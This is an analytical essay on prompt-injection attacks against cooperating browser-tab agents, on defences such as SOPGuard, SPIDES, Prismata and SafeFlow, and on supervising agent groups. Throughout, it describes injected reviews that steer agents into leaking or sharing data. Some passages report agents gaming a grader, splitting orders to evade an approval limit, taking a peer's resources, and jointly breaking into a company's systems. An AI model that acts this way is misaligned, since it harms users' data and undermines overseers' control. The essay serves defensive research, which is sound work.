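VisualWebArena and SeeAct, two older research agents, generally leaked more often. Automated attacks, which reworded the instruction over many attempts, worked better than handwritten ones. For SeeAct running on o3, they raised the rate at which airline data leaked to Reddit from 42% to 84%.

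With GPT-5.4, BrowserOS leaked data to Reddit in 3 to 42% of runs, depending on the private site, but to Google Forms in 81 to 100%. One likely reason is that the user had asked the agent to fill in the form, so typing more data into it looked like part of the task. A hotel's booking form is more like Google Forms than Reddit, so its leak rate may be closer to that of Google Forms.

BrowserOS also leaked data in every run of a test without an attacker. In that test, the second page displayed the private page inside a frame, and the user asked the agent to write a summary of the whole page in a text box. The agent did more or less what the user had asked. When the two pages were separate and neither contained an attack, the researchers saw no leaks. The test with the frame is therefore weak evidence about ordinary work in separate tabs. A message from a peer might have the same effect as the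 frame, since it also puts another site's data in front of the agent, but nobody has tested that.

### SOPGuard: labels, checks and a question to the user

The researchers' remedy, SOPGuard, attaches a *data label* to everything the agent reads. A data label is a mark that travels with data and records where it came from or how sensitive it is. SOPGuard's labels record origins, and it uses them in four steps:

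1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text together with the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new, such as the total price of a flight and a room, SOPGuard has the model identify which stored items it used. The new text gets the origins of all of them.
3. Before the agent types into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's origins with the page's own.
4. If any of them differ, SOPGuard pauses the agent, names the two origins and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

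When the researchers built SOPGuard into BrowserOS, the leak rate on SOPBench fell to zero, with and without attacks, assuming that the user denies the transfers that should not happen. Tasks took 2.07 to 5.79% longer, and the agent's success rate on ordinary web tasks didn't change significantly.

In the second step, which is the most delicate, the model chooses which origins to assign to each new text. This avoids most of the false alarms that would occur if every new text got the origins of everything the agent had read so far. Under that simpler rule, a user who had checked a bank balance in the morning would get a warning when the agent answered an email in the afternoon. The researchers scored the model's choices by dividing the number of origins that the correct and chosen sets share by the number that appear in either. A perfect choice scores 1, and a choice that finds only one of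 two origins scores 0.5. With data from up to ten origins, GPT-5.4 and o3 averaged at least 0.955. GPT-5.4-mini did somewhat worse, so using a cheaper model would weaken the protection.

Because a model assigns the labels, an attacker can try to deceive it too, for example by persuading it that the text came only from the page about to receive it. When the researchers tried this, the leak rate rose only slightly, even after many more attempts, because the instruction had to deceive the model about the labels and the task at once. They accept that stronger attacks may be possible.

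In the Lisbon trip, the user wants three transfers: the landing time into the booking form, and the flight and the room into the calendar. The user would have to answer at least three questions, which is bearable. A harder problem is that a malicious transfer can involve the same two sites as a legitimate one. When the attacker's review leads the calendar agent to type an outside address into the sharing settings, the user would be asked about data moving from the booking site to the calendar. The user has just approved that pair of sites for the room, and would probably approve it again unless the question also showed the text.

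### Counting the origins in an agent's context

Trail of Bits proposed a stricter rule that needs no judgement about where a particular sentence came from. The agent's software keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the context, with each file counting as an origin of its own. What the agent may do depends only on the length of the list:

| Origins in the context | Requests the agent may make |
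| --- | --- |
| None | Any |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Several | None |

When the context contains data from several origins, nobody can tell which of them influenced the model's output, so the rule permits no requests. Trail of Bits would allow a web search only while the context is still empty, because a search returns text from many sites at once.

The rule would prevent the data theft in the Lisbon trip, but it would also keep the agents from finishing the task. A single agent that started with the calendar could send requests only to the calendar, so it couldn't open the airline's site. Three tab agents could each start work on their own sites, but once the hotel agent received the landing time, its context would contain data from the airline's origin as well as the booking site's, and it couldn't load another page of rooms. If the software ignored the origins of data received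 in messages, the agents could finish the task, but the attack would also succeed.

If the user's own words don't count as an origin, the user could type the landing time into the hotel agent's tab, but that would bring back the copying between tabs that the agents were meant to end. The rule suits jobs that stay on one site, such as comparing rooms on a single booking page, but planning the trip requires combining information from several sites.

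As a cruder short-term measure, Trail of Bits also suggests a separate browser without the user's logins, like the one Anthropic built for Claude.

### Chrome's origin sets and its critic

Chrome limits which sites an agent can combine in a task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes *Agent Origin Sets*, two lists that Chrome keeps for each task. The agent can read pages from origins on the first list, and can also click and type on pages from origins on the second. Before a new origin joins either list, a gating function that has no access to web content checks whether the site is relevant to the task. If a page contains a frame from an unlisted origin, such as an advertisement, Chrome withholds the frame from the model. Chrome also checks any address the model generates and allows only known, public ones, because an agent could otherwise hide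 private data in a link.

The first version kept only the list of sites where the agent could act. In *Future Mode Part 2*, an August post for Chrome's business customers, Berschadski (2026) describes the limit in general terms, as confining the agent to origins strictly relevant to its task.

For the Lisbon trip, all three sites are relevant, and the agents must type on all of them. The lists would keep the agents away from a site run by the attacker, but they would not stop an agent from copying appointments into the booking form or changing the calendar's sharing settings. Separate lists for each tab agent would be stricter, because the hotel agent could then never open the calendar, although it could still send a message to an agent that can.

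Chrome's second control, the *User Alignment Critic*, is a separate model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page text, so a malicious review can't reach it directly. After a veto, the agent has to plan again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. Chrome also asks for the user's approval before the agent completes a purchase, signs in with a saved password, or visits certain sensitive sites, such as a bank's.

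A critic could well stop the calendar agent from sharing the calendar, since the user did not ask for that. But neither Parker nor Berschadski reports how often a critic stops an attack. With several agents, the critic would also need the user's original request. If it got the goal only from the hotel agent's message, it would judge the action against the attacker's words, as retold by the hotel agent. Checks against the original request worked well for Xu and colleagues' office agents.

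### Delegating no more authority than an agent has

Harbor limits delegated authority by giving each agent a *capability token*, which records the actions the agent may take, the kinds of sensitive data it may accept, its budget and its expiry time. An agent that delegates work can't give the new agent a token that exceeds its own on any of these points. A chain of handoffs therefore can't increase authority, even if every agent in the chain is deceived.

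Suppose the hotel agent delegates "enter this booking" to the calendar agent. The hotel agent has no permission to write to the calendar, so the new token can't include that permission. This blocks the attack but also blocks the booking entry. For the trip task to succeed, a session with authority over all three sites would have to give each agent its own narrow token and pass the details between them, which would make that session an orchestrator.

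Peers could avoid this by *invoking* each other, which Harbor treats separately from delegating. If the calendar agent then acted under its own token, it would be using its authority on behalf of an agent that has none, making it what security researchers call a *confused deputy*. The delegation rule can't prevent this, because nobody has delegated any authority.

The rule also checks each new agent against its parent separately, so a parent with five tool calls could give five to each of three agents, 15 in total, unless Harbor also subtracts their calls from the parent's budget. A rule that only narrows permissions can narrow them too far, as happened when Xu and colleagues let models rewrite the policy at each handoff.

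Harbor also labels data, but by sensitivity instead of origin. Its five labels are credentials, payments, identity, regulated and confidential. If an agent tries to send labelled data to a tool that doesn't accept the label, Harbor blocks the call, even if the user's own settings would allow it. This could keep confidential appointments out of a booking form. It wouldn't stop the review's instruction from reaching the calendar agent, because a hotel review fits none of the five labels.

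### Labels within a page

A booking page has one origin but shows both the hotel's cancellation terms and a stranger's review. Three newer designs therefore label parts of a page.

*Prismata* does this without the site's help. For each button or field, a model is given only the user's task and the chain of page elements that enclose it, and decides whether the task requires it. Instructions elsewhere on the page therefore can't influence the decision. A second process works through the page from the outside in and labels each region by its author: the site, a user, a seller or an advertiser. No region can get more trust than the one that encloses it. Software then removes the regions that the task doesn't need and makes any other untrusted region read-only.

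The approach depends on how real pages are built. In a sample of about 90,000 places with content from outsiders, only 1.2% contained anything an agent could click or fill in. Nearly all of those had a warning sign, such as a "Reviews" heading, further out in the page structure. In about 0.1%, an attacker's text could reach the model before such a sign.

In tests with three kinds of malicious pop-up, *Prismata* reduced the share of successful attacks from 85.5% to 0.7%. On pages without attacks, the agent completed 26.6% of tasks with *Prismata* and 29.9% without it. Both figures are low because the tasks were hard and the agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini. The protection is also slow. In a test with 20 tasks, the total time for model requests rose about two and a half times, although some requests run in parallel. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked on or filled in the malicious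 content, so the tests don't show what happens when a task requires reviews and the agent passes one on.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides outsiders' content from the agent completely. If the agent needs something from a review, it asks a second model, which has no tools and may answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. An instruction such as "Share the calendar" doesn't fit any of these formats. On ten test sites, agents completed about as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. peerd's page readers also have no tools beyond their page, but they return free text, which can more easily carry an instruction.

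The third and most thorough design, *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), gives every page element two labels. One records whether the site can vouch for the content, and the other lists who may read it. The agent's context has the same two labels, and they can only become stricter. Untrusted or confidential text first appears as a placeholder, such as "var_2". The agent can ask an isolated model to work on the hidden text, or it can reveal the text and accept a stricter label on its own context.

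Two rules then apply. An agent may do something consequential on a trusted site, such as place an order, only if no untrusted text has influenced the agent. It may send data if it meets the same condition or if the receiving site is on the data's list of readers. Anything else requires the user's approval.

Zverev and colleagues tested this on 28 linked imitation websites, using 56 attacks and 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required data to move between sites. To simulate the worst case, they replaced a model's output with the attacker's choice of actions whenever a planted instruction reached the model. The averages below are calculated from their published results.

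| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, SOPGuard | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 57.9% | 91.1% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.0% | 58.2% | 88.2% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.5% | 53.2% | 58.2% | 67.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.8% | 65.7% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.5% | 73.2% | 88.9% | 82.2% |

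No attack succeeded against SPIDES. It reduced usefulness by at most 11 percentage points, with GPT-5.6 Terra. Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES than without, partly because hiding passwords and similar text from the main model avoided some refusals by Anthropic's safety filters. Content masking as Nikolić and colleagues designed it let through 4.6 to 6.8% of attacks. All the successful attacks used false data instead of instructions, since a wrong "yes" or a wrong price is still a permitted answer.

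SOPGuard did poorly here despite its zero on SOPBench because the new test included attacks that stay on one site. In one, a direct message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email into the public profile. Both are on the same origin, so SOPGuard never asked for approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address but blocked the click on "Save changes" because the direct message had influenced that click. In a legitimate task that compared a price on two sites, SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs and SPIDES in four.

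The calendar attack also takes place on one site. Making the calendar public might take one click and no typing, so SOPGuard would have no text to check. SPIDES would block the click if its software had recorded that a review influenced the calendar agent.

SPIDES has its own drawbacks. It required 1.84 approvals per completed task, against 0.22 for SOPGuard, and each task cost between $0.37 and $1.42, roughly twice as much as without protection. Website operators also have to label their pages, and a wrong label undermines the guarantee. Nikolić and colleagues found that 15 to 30 short rules per site were enough for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. That is a modest amount of work, but a small guesthouse has little reason to do it.

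### Which limits survive a message between agents

All of these browser defences were built for an agent that reads pages itself. *Prismata* mentions groups of agents only as a theoretical use. No study has tested these limits with several tab agents, so the table below is inferred from how each limit works.

| Limit | What must reach the receiving agent's software | Result if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
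| A fixed list of sites for each agent | Nothing | The limit still holds, but the agent can be misused on its own sites |
| *Prismata*'s choice of buttons, Chrome's critic | The user's original request | A peer's message can pass for the user's task |
| Harbor's delegation rule | The sender's token | The receiver acts on its own authority |
| The origin-count rule, SOPGuard | The origins behind the message | Text from the booking site appears to have no outside origin |
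| SPIDES | Whether the content is trusted, and who may read it | The receiver can't tell a review from the user's request |

The first two rows are encouraging for the Lisbon trip. If *Prismata* ran in the calendar tab and had the user's request to add a trip, it would probably disable the sharing button regardless of what the hotel agent wrote. The methods in the last two rows depend on labels being passed from one tab to the other.

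*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this matters. The system labels risky steps in a group of agents' work, such as reading private data or sending something outside, and copies the labels along every message and handoff. It holds back irreversible actions until it can check the whole chain that led to them. On four benchmarks, one of which covers harmful tasks for web agents, attacks succeeded in 69.3% of cases without a defence and 12.7% with SafeFlow. When only three of the seven labels could cross between agents, the success rate rose to 22.8%. In a separate test, attacks succeeded in 25.4% of cases when the system had access only to each agent's own step, and 12.4% when it had access to everything earlier in the chain. These agents didn't work in browser tabs, but a defence for tabs should also depend on the information passed at handoffs.

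A summary must also inherit the labels of its inputs. The summary "Room booked, 574 euros, please share the calendar" contains none of the review's original wording, so a search for copied text would find nothing. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), nobody yet knows how to trace labels reliably through a language model, so developers have to assume the output carries the labels of all the inputs.

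That assumption is safe, but among peers it soon makes the labels useless. The flight agent's message carries the airline's label, and the hotel agent's reply carries both the airline's and the booking site's. Once the calendar agent has answered, anything the agents write may carry all three labels. SOPGuard would then have to treat every entry as suspect, even a room search on the booking site. Its own method of having the model choose is more precise, but it relies on a model that may already be deceived. A compromise would be to send facts as separate fields, each with its own label, so that a program could copy "21:40, from the airline" without a model rewriting it, though free text would still inherit every label.

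The restriction can also take effect only when the agent reads untrusted data. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system in which a subagent keeps its tools, but the system limits its calls after it has read such data. Under this rule, a calendar agent could work freely until it read the hotel agent's message. After that, it might still add events but need approval to change who can see them.

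Software outside the agents should keep the labels, since a compromised agent could drop a label or attach one that falsely marks data as harmless. In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) give this job to the software layer that handles tool calls. That layer signs each label and keeps its own record of what has entered each agent's context, so an agent can't get a dangerous call approved by presenting a valid label from other data. In their test, all 24 attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with this one. Simpler tracking inside the agents' own program worked equally well until a label had to pass through a compromised agent.

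This protection covers only traffic that passes through the layer. In a browser, the extension's service worker could serve as this layer for messages it delivers, because it can identify the tab that sent each one. It would not detect a line that the hotel agent writes in a shared itinerary and the calendar agent reads an hour later. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, handles the equivalent problem for files by storing the labels with each file, so that they persist between sessions. An online document has nowhere to store such labels unless its operator provides a place for them.

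Even with perfect labels, checking actions one at a time can miss harm that two agents cause together, such as the earlier theft of appointments through the booking form. The agent in the calendar tab would appear to be answering a colleague, and the critic there may not check messages at all. The agent in the hotel tab would appear to be filling in an ordinary field on the correct site.

When Dai and colleagues deliberately split harmful tasks between agents in this way, 88.0% of attacks succeeded without a defence. GuardAgent, a defence that examines the current request and the pending action, reduced that to 43.6%, and SafeFlow reduced it to 20.9%. For tab agents, the check before the booking form is sent would therefore have to cover the record of both tabs, including the message that passed the appointments between them.

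## Supervising a group of agents

A check that covers both tabs treats the agents as a group. Researchers on multi-agent safety argue that this is necessary because agents that pass their own tests can still fail as a group. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Such failures can happen without an attacker. When the Lisbon trip went 35 euros over budget, the flight and hotel agents had each stayed within the figure they had.

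### Good agents in a bad group

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a traffic simulation in which models trained on different driving rules failed to coordinate. One copy of GPT-3.5 was trained on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

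The researchers built the clash into the training and gave the models no chance to agree on a side. Tab agents can ask each other questions, but only if they notice something to settle. Suppose the flight agent copies the arrival date from an American site as 05/11/2027, meaning May 11. A hotel agent on a European site could book a room for 5 November, even though neither agent had misread its own site.

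*Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely* (Bakker, 2026) provides stronger evidence because only the connections between the agents changed. Groups of 32 coding agents worked on a hard optimisation problem. In some groups, every agent could see all the others' attempts and scores. In others, each agent could see those of only three or six others. With full visibility, more than half the agents settled on descendants of a single program about twice as fast as with limited visibility, although that program was only slightly ahead when they chose it.

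With full visibility, once one agent found a way to raise its score on the local grader without writing a better program, nearly all the others copied it. Over 90% of those late gains disappeared on a separate test that the agents couldn't see. The exploit spread in all four fully visible runs, while the sparse networks contained it in 12 of 13 runs. The sample is small because each run is expensive. The results also apply mainly to larger groups, since an agent in a three-tab group has only two peers to copy.

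### Which failures need competing owners

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether the agents are supposed to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but their actions don't fit together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where they should compete. One of their case studies covers pricing software at German petrol stations.

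When all the tab agents belong to one user, the main risk is miscoordination, which Hammond and colleagues expect to become less common as models get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion, which usually involve agents with different owners, could get worse as agents improve, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing its own side's interests. For example, a booking site's sales agent could conflict with the user's hotel agent, and rival hotels' agents could collude to keep their bids high.

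The report also lists seven risk factors, most of which don't depend on who owns the agents:

| Risk factor | What it means | Among one user's tab agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things | Only the flight agent has read the airline's page |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or connections change the whole group | Two agents depend on one agent's landing time |
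| Selection pressures | Training and customers' choices favour bad behaviour | Vendors might favour agents that finish bookings over agents that ask questions |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in feedback loops | The flight moves from Tuesday to Wednesday and back |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others can rely on | Mostly a problem between owners |
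| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that no member has | One agent can read appointments and another can send them out |
| Multi-agent security | Groups offer attackers new routes | A hotel review reaches the calendar agent |

The examples in the last column apply the factors to the Lisbon trip and are not findings. The evidence behind the factors is uneven. For network effects, the researchers had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. By the eighth rewrite, the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text had fallen from about 96% to under 60%. For emergent agency, the researchers knew of no case among advanced agents in early 2025.

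Reid and colleagues, at Australia's Gradient Institute, start from a situation closer to browser tabs, in which one organisation controls every agent. They identify six failure modes and rate how exposed each arrangement is:

| Failure mode | One agent | Orchestrator | Peers on one shared task | Peers with separate tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent's unpredictable error spreads | High | High | High | High |
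| Messages lose or change meaning | – | High | High | High |
| Agents on similar models share blind spots | – | High | High | High |
| Agents reinforce each other's mistakes | – | Some | High | High |
| Agents misjudge what others know or intend | – | Some | High | High |
| Agents' separate goals work against each other | – | Some | Some | High |

The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, not on failure rates. Tab agents fall somewhere between the last two columns because they work on the same trip but each handles its own part. The fifth failure would occur if the flight agent didn't mention the late landing because it assumed the hotel agent had seen the airline's page.

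The last row shows that agents can conflict even without competing owners. In an invented example, Reid and colleagues describe a company with one agent that keeps shelves full and another that saves cash. When the second agent starts requiring approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

snats, in *The agents, they just want to talk*, describes an informal trial in which something similar happened. Five agents running on GPT-5.6 each had a small allowance of tokens and could draw more from a common pool. In one run they left each other helpful notes. In another, with smaller allowances and a name on every message, one agent took 1,750 tokens from a peer that had started with 2,000. A tool allowed this, though the instructions never mentioned it. The instructions did tell each agent to live as long as possible, which set the agents against each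 other from the start.

A developer could make the same mistake by asking one agent for the cheapest flight and another for the cheapest room. A flight that saves 30 euros but lands at 23:50 is a bad choice if the late arrival requires a 50-euro taxi ride. Both agents should aim for the best overall trip within 900 euros.

### Testing the assembled group

Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole group in four stages, each with more at stake than the last. For the Lisbon trip, a developer could proceed as follows:

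1. Run the three agents in a simple simulation with invented flights and rooms.
2. Move them to realistic copies of the three sites, sealed off from the real ones.
3. Let a few volunteers make real bookings, with extra supervision.
4. Release the agents and keep monitoring them for known and new failures.

The developer can also introduce problems on purpose, such as a missing landing time, an airline site that goes offline halfway through, or a faulty agent that claims the user has approved everything. The developer should have a single agent attempt the same trips, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the group does better. Changing an agent's instructions or tools effectively creates a different agent, so a vendor that updates the model behind one tab should test all three again.

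Successful tests are limited evidence that a group of agents won't fail occasionally. If a group fails on a proportion *p* of trips, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 100, that chance is about 5%, so a hundred trips without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3%.

Simulations also leave out much of what happens on real websites, so Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor. With a factor of five, a group that fails on 2% of simulated trips would have an estimated failure rate of 10%. After a hundred flawless trips, the observed rate is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero. It would be safer to multiply the 3% failure rate that the tests couldn't rule out, which gives 15%. The size of the factor is a matter of judgement.

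The third stage can also mislead because volunteers who read every message may correct misunderstandings that would go unnoticed after release. The developer should therefore reduce supervision gradually and see whether failures rise.

The case for testing groups is strong because the driving and coding experiments both revealed problems that tests of individual agents would have missed. The four stages are only a recommendation. Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to hinder joint tests of agents from different vendors, and they suggest governments could help coordinate them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes that agents for higher-risk sectors might have to go through a sealed test environment before they are used, while those for low-risk sectors might not. A hotel booking would probably count as low-risk, even though the same agents can read the user's calendar.

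### Tracing a result to its sources

When a test or a real booking goes wrong, someone has to find out which step caused the error. Suppose the user's calendar shows a dinner at 21:45, five minutes after the plane lands. A useful log would link the entry to the calendar agent's action, the action to the flight agent's message giving a 20:40 landing, and that message to the airline's page. If the log also contains the text of the page as the agent saw it, the user can see that the page had 21:40 and that the flight agent introduced the mistake. Without the saved text, a later change to the page could hide where the mistake came from.

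Each log entry therefore needs to identify the entries it drew on, as well as the agent, the time and the model version. As with data labels, the browser extension rather than the agents should keep the log. Hammond and colleagues propose tamper-evident logs, in which any later change is detectable. They also warn about privacy. A complete log of the Lisbon trip would contain the user's appointments and payment details, so it would need protection too.

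Logs of what agents did are more reliable than logs of why they did it. Reid and colleagues note that an agent's stated reasoning may not match the computation that produced its action. The flight agent might explain its subtraction as a time-zone correction because that sounds plausible. People judge logs better than models do, but they are slow and expensive, and a model reading the logs can make things up. Reid and colleagues therefore advise checking the model's verdicts against human ones, and repeating the check whenever the task, the model or the arrangement changes.

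The best evidence for tracing comes from automated use. In the SafeFlow experiments, access to the earlier steps in the chain roughly halved the success rate of attacks. No one has tested whether a log would help an ordinary user find a mistake.

### Agent identity and accountability

A log is only useful if the agent names in it are reliable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving agents IDs, which could carry certifications and link an agent to the person or organisation behind it. An ID could also link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. If the hotel agent started three sub-agents on different booking sites, anyone investigating a double booking could connect all three to the same request.

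Some existing tools do part of this. Websites can tell software clients apart by their access keys, but those keys don't cover exchanges between agents. Internet addresses don't reliably identify one agent either, and three tabs in one browser would normally share an address. IDs also bring new risks, because attackers could steal them or use them to target a particular user's agents. Like a signature, an ID doesn't show whether an injected instruction prompted the request.

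Identifying the agent that made a mistake doesn't settle who has to pay for it. As Reid and colleagues point out, agents are not accountable for what they do, so responsibility has to rest with people or organisations. Hammond and colleagues describe two legal difficulties. If neither the user nor the developer intended the harm or should have expected it, neither may be liable. And if several agents contributed, a court has to divide the responsibility. Existing law can help with the second difficulty, for example by making each responsible party liable for the whole loss, but there were few court decisions on AI agents when Hammond and colleagues wrote.

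When three tabs run under one account, there is little reason to look for a responsible party beyond the user, the vendor and the websites. Responsibility is harder to assign when the agents have different owners. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, asks whether a person harmed by a result that many agents produced can reach anyone with the authority to correct it. If the user's hotel agent and the hotel's sales agent agree on the wrong room, the user can correct only their own agent. Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, an interview with the philosopher Christian List, raise a related problem, which is that laws deal with individuals and organisations, and a swarm is neither. List helped to develop the idea of "group agency", which treats a collective such as a company as an agent with its own goals.

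*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers a much larger population of agents. It argues that human-level general abilities could first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills instead of in a single system. It proposes closed or partly closed "sandbox economies", where agents trade under market rules backed by audits, reputations and oversight, but reports no experimental results. Audits would also work for agents in browser tabs, but reputations would be of little use among three agents that work together for ten minutes.

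### A stop control for every tab

Stopping one tab agent may not stop the task, because its peers can still act on messages it has already sent. A group needs a single control that blocks further actions in every tab, discards undelivered messages and ends background jobs such as the scripts that Ash left running. The control also has to stop agents running on the vendor's servers, since closing a tab doesn't necessarily end them. It should record any payment already under way, such as one for a room, so that the user knows about it.

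Hammond and colleagues mention two precedents for a control that stops a group of agents. Financial markets have circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too sharply, and researchers on autonomous weapons have argued that people must be able to end an operation. Neither shows how well a stop control would work on a group of language-model agents, and no study cited here has tested one on tab agents.

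Hammond and colleagues also propose ways to undo what agents have done. That would help with a wrong calendar entry, but not with appointments that a stranger has already read. It is better to choose reversible actions from the start, as the user did by asking for refundable fares.

Government security agencies take the same view. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on May 1 with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls the 30-page document the first cybersecurity guidance from these five countries specifically about AI agents. According to the website TinyFish, the agencies advise organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency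 gains". This advice is not a measurement of what works, but it suits a user who can't test the agents personally.

### Human approval at consequential steps

Reid and colleagues recommend approval gates for actions that are hard to reverse. Their general principle is to control what an agent can do instead of trying to perfect its reasoning, much as companies let only certain employees authorise large payments. For the Lisbon trip, the agents could search freely but would need the user's approval to pay, to change who can see the calendar, or to send personal data to anyone new.

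When an agent is part of a group, its approval request also has to show where the whole group stands, such as its total spending against the budget. Suppose the user has approved the 350-euro flight and now sees a request to pay 585 euros for a room. The price looks reasonable, and the hotel agent treats it as within the budget. If the request also shows a total of 935 euros against a limit of 900, the user can catch the mistake. A program should fill in the amount and recipient from the payment itself, because the hotel agent's description could be wrong or come from an attacker.

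Approval works only if people pay attention. Reid and colleagues warn of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a system too much, especially if it is usually right. People who stop doing a task may also lose the skill to judge it. Someone who hasn't booked a flight in two years may no longer notice that a fare excludes luggage. SOPGuard's zero leak rate assumed that the user would refuse every improper transfer, and real users won't always do so. Developers therefore have good reason to reserve approval for a few important steps. None of these sources measures how well users stay attentive as requests arrive from several agents, so the right number of steps is an open question.

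### Can people supervise many agents?

*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, September 2026) argues that large swarms of agents should be illegal. It says agents need a person in the loop, which is possible only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". *How to control an agent swarm* (Krishnan, August 2026) instead suggests whistleblowing and "civic reminders" among the agents themselves. Both articles followed OpenAI's report that agents in one of its tests had worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

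Davenport cites a Google DeepMind paper that draws on research into how communities manage shared resources. According to the paper, a community's ability to govern a resource depends above all on how easily it can monitor the resource's use. The paper expresses the hope that agents will monitor each other but acknowledges that nobody has worked out how. Davenport concludes that people have to do the monitoring and that groups of agents must therefore stay small.

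Davenport's limit of ten is an estimate, and the number of agents is only a rough guide to the work of supervising them. In the earlier example of a message storm with a hop limit of four, three agents produced 31 messages and ten produced 7,381. At five seconds a message, a person could read the 31 messages in under three minutes but would need more than ten hours to read the 7,381. Ten agents that rarely message each other would be far easier to follow.

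Even one agent can write more than a person can read. In Bakker's experiment, each agent produced about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A supervisor therefore has to watch selected actions, such as payments, rather than read everything. If those actions are chosen well, one supervisor could manage more than ten agents.

A ban would also need a definition of a swarm. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, Newport explains that the swarms in popular coding tools usually consist of a main loop that breaks a task into steps and sends them to secondary loops. Newport sees this as a way of managing prompts. An ordinary coding assistant could exceed Davenport's limit within minutes if a law counted every loop, but counting only the main loop would miss groups with a lot of hidden activity.

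Krishnan's approach has no such limit, because the number of watchers grows with the number of agents. But Krishnan also describes the models as gullible and able to inject instructions into each other, which applies to the watchers too. The earlier experiments gave mixed results. A short warning worked well against self-spreading ideas, which supports reminders, but a reviewer agent was unreliable and agents often gave in to a mistaken majority. An agent that is supposed to report its peers could give in to them in the same way.

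Agents could still be useful as an early warning if their reports go to a person or program that can stop the group. For the Lisbon trip, the calendar agent might report that the hotel agent asked for the user's other appointments without any reason to need them. The software should block that request even if the calendar agent doesn't report it. With only three agents, Davenport's human supervisor is also realistic, so a user doesn't have to choose between the two approaches.

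### Should peers be used at all?

Using a single agent avoids the need to supervise a group. Most current products work this way, and one agent could plan the Lisbon trip alone. A single agent also has the lowest exposure in Reid and colleagues' table. In the earlier comparisons, peer agents did about as well as a single agent on average, but much worse when each step depended on the one before.

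Hammond and colleagues give three general reasons to use several agents: parts of the job have to happen separately and at the same time, one agent can't handle the whole job, or the others can carry on if one fails. None applies strongly to planning a trip from three web pages. Searching the pages one after another takes slightly longer, the information for the whole trip fits easily in one agent's context, and the calendar agent can't replace a hotel agent that has failed.

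A better argument for a second agent is that it can spot what the first one missed. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes the experience of Clement Pang, a software founder who spent six months building a system for large groups of agents. He found that code reviewers who hadn't seen the earlier discussion regularly spotted an option that the first agent had missed. This is one developer's experience, but it fits the finding that agents do better when they answer independently before they confer. In the Lisbon trip, a fresh agent could read only the user's request and the finished bookings, and it might notice that the fare isn't refundable. It wouldn't need to exchange messages with the other agents while they work.

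Security is another reason for separation. An agent that reads hotel reviews but can't open the calendar is safer than one that can do both. This benefit comes from the restrictions, not from free communication between agents, and an orchestrator can restrict its workers in the same way. But the orchestrator then becomes the weak point. Reid and colleagues warn that its mistakes affect every worker, because the workers generally don't see the whole task. In the office experiments, teams under supervisors also took unauthorised actions far more often than teams of peers did. The risk should be lower if the orchestrator passes on the user's exact words and a program checks each action against them.

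Users may not decide how their agents are organised for much longer. Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, had expected people to design how agents work together, as managers organise a company, but now concludes that AI can learn to organise work. If Mollick is right, a user may ask for a trip without knowing whether one agent or twelve will plan it. Testing would become harder, since the arrangement could change from one request to the next. Any limit on the number of agents would have to be built into the software.

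Peer agents make most sense when no single orchestrator is acceptable to everyone. If a colleague is also travelling to Lisbon, the two users' calendar agents have to agree on a time for dinner, but the users may not want each other's software to read their whole calendars. The agents could exchange only proposed times. Because the agents have different owners, the user's stop control would work on only one of them.
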